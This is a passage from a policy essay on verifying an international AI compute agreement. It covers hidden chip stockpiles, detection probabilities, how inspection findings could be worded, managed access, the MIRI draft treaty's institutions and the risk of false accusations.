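That reply is only partly convincing. Detection makes it less likely that China keeps a hidden stock, but it does not shrink a stock that goes undetected. Larger projects are probably easier to find, so undetected ones will tend to be smaller, though nobody knows by how much. By the same six-times rule, tripling the stock would cut the time needed from a decade to a little over four years. The parties could still respond in that time if they found the project early, but they could no longer wait for better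 tools. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and private ways of auditing AI work have made the parties very confident that no hidden project exists. A member of the group thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will arrive if development pauses as described.

A given number of hidden chips matters more if everyone else has fewer. One reader proposed destroying many of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. A member of the group thought this might be at least as good as the group's own plan, but warned that while diplomats argued for years about how to restart AI development safely, a project with 100,000 hidden chips could make its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient and come close to automating AI research. The same 100,000 chips would give it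 little advantage in a world with 200 million.

The reader replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would not want a secret project, and that spies would probably find one anyway. A secretly built superintelligence would also have less to work with than under the group's plan, where its owner could seize part of the huge declared clusters and connect them to an economy full of robots and drones. Another commenter objected that fear alone would not stop cheating, because each government could still gain power by going slightly further than the agreement allows.

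Abundant declared compute helps honest states stay ahead of a hidden project, but it also gives a successful cheater more compute to capture and would make any race faster if the agreement collapsed. Another commenter argued that hidden stocks would tend to shrink over a long ban, as chips failed, officials changed their minds and owners sold to buy-back programs. This shrinkage would help most if the limit on new chips held.

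### A strict limit and a permissive one

The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is close to the strict end. It would limit an unregistered cluster to 16 H100e and a training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Rahman, it would also ban later adjustments to a model above 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor initial runs above 10²² FLOP. The agreement would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

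The two main thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At a third of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about three years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unregistered cluster could not quickly exceed the training limit. Rahman warns that several small clusters working together could. The 100,000 H100e in State A's certificate would exceed the limit in about four hours.

No verifier could certify that a country has no unregistered cluster above 16 H100e, because such a cluster would draw only about 21 kilowatts, as much as about 20 American homes. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is 660,000 H100e, enough for about 41,000 such clusters. A verifier would have to certify that the country's total hidden compute is below a much higher limit, and use the registration rule for early warning. If customs officers found 40 unregistered chips in a warehouse, they would have found a violation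 whatever the chips were for. Several such finds might form the kind of pattern James Baker had in mind.

The certified total would still have to be low, because honest states in a strict regime have few chips with which to respond. Suppose they had also dismantled their chip industries and needed ten years to rebuild them, and that detection took two years. The tolerable stock in the example would then be 20,000 H100e if methods did not improve, and only about 2,000 if they improved by 50% a year. The parties could tolerate more if they were willing to shut down a hidden site by force instead of trying to outpace it. A strict agreement therefore depends heavily on a credible threat of force, which its members may be reluctant to carry out against a nuclear power.

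*AI 2040* would allow far more declared compute, so its verifier would have to account for a much larger stock. One reader quoted its target as "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". With a stock of 200 million H100e, the unverified 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e, twice State A's limit. By the group's argument, declared projects could easily stay ahead of a hidden project with that much compute.

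If a certificate of absence had to meet that confidence level, a verifier starting from a 50% prior would need a detection probability of 99.99%. Demonstrating this in trials would take about 30,000 successes in a row, compared with 29 for a detection probability of 90%. A permissive agreement can tolerate a large hidden stock, but a verifier is unlikely to have evidence that would justify that much confidence about the stock's size.

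### Planning for the worst case

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against this kind of demand. Writing with James McKeon, Panda argues that good verification means avoiding "worst-case thinking and planning". The more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst case. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

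In the worked example, the worst case is tenfold yearly progress and five years to detect and respond. A negotiator who planned for it would insist that State A hide no more than 15 H100e. Since no one could verify that, there would be no agreement, and State A could use all its chips without telling anyone. Panda's warning is persuasive here. The fair comparison is between a treaty under which some chips might stay hidden and no treaty at all, just as the Senate had to weigh a few hidden missiles against the destruction of more than 1,800.

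But the warning has limits. The United States could live with some hidden Soviet missiles because it had thousands of nuclear weapons of its own. Daley points out that a lead in AI might become a lasting monopoly, which would leave the parties unable to repair the damage from a missed violation. They would be wiser to plan for a bad but credible case, such as threefold progress and three years to detect and respond. In the example, that would mean a limit of about 27,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what State A's certificate allows.

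## What could an AI verification body certify, and on what evidence?

An AI verification body could certify that it searched a state using methods with a stated chance of exposing a hidden stock of compute above the agreed limit, and that it found none. It could not certify that the state has nothing hidden. Daley accepts that this is true of any agreement on AI ("We will not prove the negative") and asks instead for monitoring that catches serious cheating early enough for others to respond. Governments could still misread the body's finding, however its staff worded it.

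### Four ways to word a finding

| Form | Example | What a government learns | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indication | "We found no indication of undeclared compute in State A." | Inspectors looked, and nothing alarmed them | State A has no hidden chips |
| Bounded statement | "It is at least 90% probable that State A's undeclared stock was below 100,000 H100e." | A quantity and a level of confidence | State A may hide 99,000, or the 90% is a measurement |
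| Graded scale | "Confidence in State A is moderate, down from high." | Whether confidence is rising or falling | A ranking of states by honesty |
| Evidence, no verdict | "Inspectors visited 140 sites. The chip balance is 30,000 H100e short." | Facts it can weigh for itself | The shortfall, quoted alone, proves cheating |

The IAEA uses the phrase "no indication", which its staff can nearly always defend. But the phrase doesn't show how much a verifier has inspected, since it could be just as truthful after visits to three buildings as after visits to three thousand.

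The bounded statement is much more informative, but its 90% figure depends partly on the verifier's prior, and an international agency could hardly announce that it had started with a 30% probability that the United States was cheating. It could instead publish only its detection probability. Some readers would then misread an 80% chance of detection as a 20% chance that State A is cheating, when the actual chance depends on each government's prior.

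Grades are easier to read than a report without a verdict, and the verification body can lower a grade from high to moderate without accusing anyone. Each grade would need a definition tied to the evidence. Otherwise governments would lobby over the grades, and a state at war would look dishonest because inspectors could not get in. A report without a verdict suits the United States and China, which have large intelligence services to interpret it, but Uruguay probably has nobody who can judge whether a Chinese chip plant's reported yield is plausible.

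The most defensible finding would combine a bounded statement with the main evidence and leave out the prior:

> In 2027 the verifier's methods had an estimated 70 to 85% chance of detecting an undeclared stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more in State A. The verifier found no such stock. The estimate accounts for two military bases that inspectors could not enter. In the chip balance, 30,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, which is within the expected error.

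A government that had thought State A was 50% likely to be cheating would now put the chance at 13 to 23%. One that had started at 10% would now put it at 2 to 3%.

### The evidence behind a finding

To make such a statement, the verifier would need five kinds of evidence. If one is missing, it should claim less.

| Evidence | What it adds | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A reconciled chip inventory | A limit on how many chips could be hidden anywhere | Report on declared chips only |
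| Access to fabrication plants | An independent check on output and yield | Give no limit for a state that makes its own chips |
| The right to visit undeclared places | A way to follow up leads | Say "no indication" at most |
| Information from states and whistleblowers | Sites that appear in no record | Lower the detection probability, probably by a lot |
| Resolved anomalies | Assurance that a gap is not the hidden stock | Postpone the finding and list the open questions |

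*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the MIRI draft agreement, which has the most detailed rules for an inventory. Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e, with locations and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified its destruction.

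That last rule is sensible but would not help much at first. In State A's balance, it would remove the error from failed chips, but the combined error would fall only from about 46,000 to 44,000 H100e. Most of the error comes from not knowing how many chips State A acquired before counting began.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 IAEA tools and rates hardware inventory reports low on feasibility, because no central body has the power to demand them. It rates a shared database of public information high, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's database collects news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. Work on an AI version could start now, though a state hiding chips will publish little that would help find them.

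Krawec attributes the Agency's success to cross-checking its sources, which works only if they are independent. If State A supplies both its chip declaration and the electricity data used to check it, a match between them is weak evidence.

A state may also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that refusal indicates a violation, or make refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule seems safer because State A would lose its certificate for turning inspectors away, but the verifier would not claim that it had hidden chips.

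### Why assurance and secrecy conflict

Iraq shows why refusing inspections is poor evidence of guilt. In the years before the 2003 war, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the obstruction to concern for Saddam Hussein's safety. The Iraqi office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to attack him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

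Coe and Vaynman argue that the same conflict has prevented many other agreements. In their account, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal (the security requirement). If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

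Their model includes a formula for the least monitoring that would work. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, it becomes:

minimum detection chance = ((λG − k) ÷ S − λ) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and k is the project's cost. G is how much better off the state would be if the project succeeded than if it got caught, and S is the value of the deal it would lose. If λ is 30%, k is 1 and S is 4, inspectors need a 29% chance of detecting the project in each period when G is 10, and an 82% chance when G is 15. Monitoring therefore has to be more intrusive when G is larger, and G would be very large for a decisive lead in AI. In the model, everyone learns of a success immediately. A state might instead hide a secretly trained model and keep benefiting from the deal, so the chance of detection needed for AI could be higher still.

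A state may refuse inspections because they would reveal a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain objected partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government that closes its data centers to inspectors might likewise be hiding a shortage of working chips.

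Chips are harder to inspect than warships because they also have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Daley draws on their comparison between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but it may serve paying customers, weapons designers and intelligence analysts on the same day.

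Daley adds that better analysis can make the conflict worse. New software can extract secrets from records that looked harmless, though optimists expect it and new sensors to let verifiers learn more while intruding less. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a list of outages might reveal how reliable a country's data centers are. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems could find in stored records. It therefore hands over less, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

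Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about technology, because spy satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union limit missiles in 1972 without inspectors. Both arguments can be right, since a photograph of a missile silo reveals little else, while a data center's records can reveal much about its work. Rivals will also analyze satellite images and intercepted messages with or without a treaty, so the harm should be measured by what the treaty's own records add. Daley's worry is therefore more serious for records of what chips do than for chip counts.

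### Managed access and its limits

Supporters of inspections reply that inspectors don't have to see everything. Under managed access, the two sides agree in advance what inspectors may look at and what the host may cover up. During the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States gave up on inspections anywhere at any time. It then proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

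Researchers have proposed several equivalents for AI. Daley wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Some researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would hold up against a hostile state. The Oxford Martin School describes a data center that both sides have checked, where they could run tests on confidential data without exposing it. AI Frontiers instead proposes human auditors who would use companies' existing systems for recording employees' screens. This would catch a lot, but it is close to the kind of access Daley expects states to refuse.

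Inspectors need less information to certify a claim about hidden chips than to check what declared chips are doing. At a military base, for example, they might only have to measure the power lines at the fence. A base that can draw no more than 5 MW could run fewer than 6,000 H100e, assuming chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The measurement would miss chips in storage and any power from the base's own generators.

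States may refuse to give inspectors access to military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, where visits could have given the United States a list of targets. They think a deal with complete access might have been impossible. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers will provide some of the missing information.

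Inspectors could greatly overestimate their chance of finding hidden compute if they ignore how a state would choose its hiding place. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding a hidden stock anywhere except on closed bases, where they have no chance. If there is a 20% chance that State A would hide its stock on a closed base, the overall detection probability is 72%. But State A knows which bases are closed. If that raises the chance of its using one to 80%, the detection probability falls to 18%. Inspectors who initially thought State A was 50% likely to be cheating would then lower that estimate only to 45% after finding nothing. The verifier should state that its finding does not cover the closed bases.

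### Who should decide?

Panda and McKeon observe that AI researchers often mix two nuclear models: checks by an agency such as the IAEA, and arms control treaties, in which the parties judge each other's compliance.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favors an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor countries' own AI rules. Its permanent staff could apply the same standards everywhere and improve with practice, but the United States and China would each suspect staff who were the other's citizens. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests relying on countries without frontier labs, which have no companies of their own to favor and no advanced program that could use a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia but acknowledges that Australia's alliance with the United States makes it unlikely to seem neutral to China. Inspectors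 from a country without frontier labs could also pass secrets to an ally, and the infiltration of the Iraq inspection teams shows that employing inspectors through a neutral body is not enough to prevent this.

Scher and colleagues would give the final say to a political council, which at first would have only two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. Each country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The consensus rule would apparently also let it block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

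This flaw is serious but has a known remedy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, lets a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, stopping an inspection would take both votes.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for the vetoes by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body collects. Neither would then have to trust the staff's conclusions, but each country's records, including the locations of its chips, would go straight to its main rival. Scher and colleagues consider concentrated chips an advantage because other parties could more easily disable them if necessary. Under Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, that vulnerability is a reason for the inspected state to refuse.

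The best arrangement is probably for the verification body's staff to publish the evidence and the detection probability, for governments to judge compliance, and for a council to decide the consequences. The inspected state could not veto visits, which may be the hardest part for the United States and China to accept.

Some skeptics think that no institution of this kind suits AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to apply arms control, which counts and caps weapons, to a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. The objection is strong against a certificate of a country's power in AI, since the same chips can do more each year, but weaker against one that covers only the chips, which inspectors can count. The chips' economic importance still makes governments less willing to accept limits. Panda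 and McKeon, who favor more work on AI verification, agree that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in the nuclear case.

### False accusations and lost certificates

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the technical body would have no intelligence service and rely on governments for important leads. Intelligence-sharing agreements commonly forbid the recipient to pass information on without the source's permission, so State A might never see the evidence against it. The verifier should treat a tip as a reason to investigate and announce a violation only if its own inspectors have confirmed one.

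Most alarms could be false even if the methods are good. Suppose 50 states belong to the agreement and one is cheating. The verifier has a 70% chance of catching it in a given year, and each honest state has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. The verifier would average about 2.5 false alarms and 0.7 real ones a year, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A false alarm could have severe consequences, because the draft agreement would let a party with credible evidence attack another's data centers as a last resort. The council would review the attack but would not have to approve it first.

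The draft sets short deadlines to settle disputes before they reach that point. An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council ordered an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Speed is necessary because a training run might take only a week. But five days is very little time to explain a gap in chip records, given that Megaspeed's is still unresolved after a year. A complaint also warns the suspect before officials are watching the site, so a government that suspects a particular building should have satellites watching it before filing a complaint.

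The rules should make clear that a state could lose its certificate without having cheated. Staff could suspend a certificate automatically if the state missed a register update or refused a visit, or if a war kept inspectors out. They would restore it after regaining access and recounting the chips. Certificates with an expiry date would lapse if nobody renewed them. Withdrawing a certificate would mean the original finding was wrong, for example if inspectors discovered in 2029 that State A had hidden a large stock throughout 2027.

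A discovery like that would also weaken the findings about every other state. Suppose experts had thought the verifier's detection probability was equally likely to be 50% or 95%, an average of about 73%. A miss is ten times as likely at 50% as at 95%, so one confirmed miss would lower their average estimate to 54%. If another state had a 50% chance of cheating before it passed the same search, the probability that it was cheating despite passing would rise from 22% to 31%. The verifier would also have to reissue that state's certificate with the lower detection probability.
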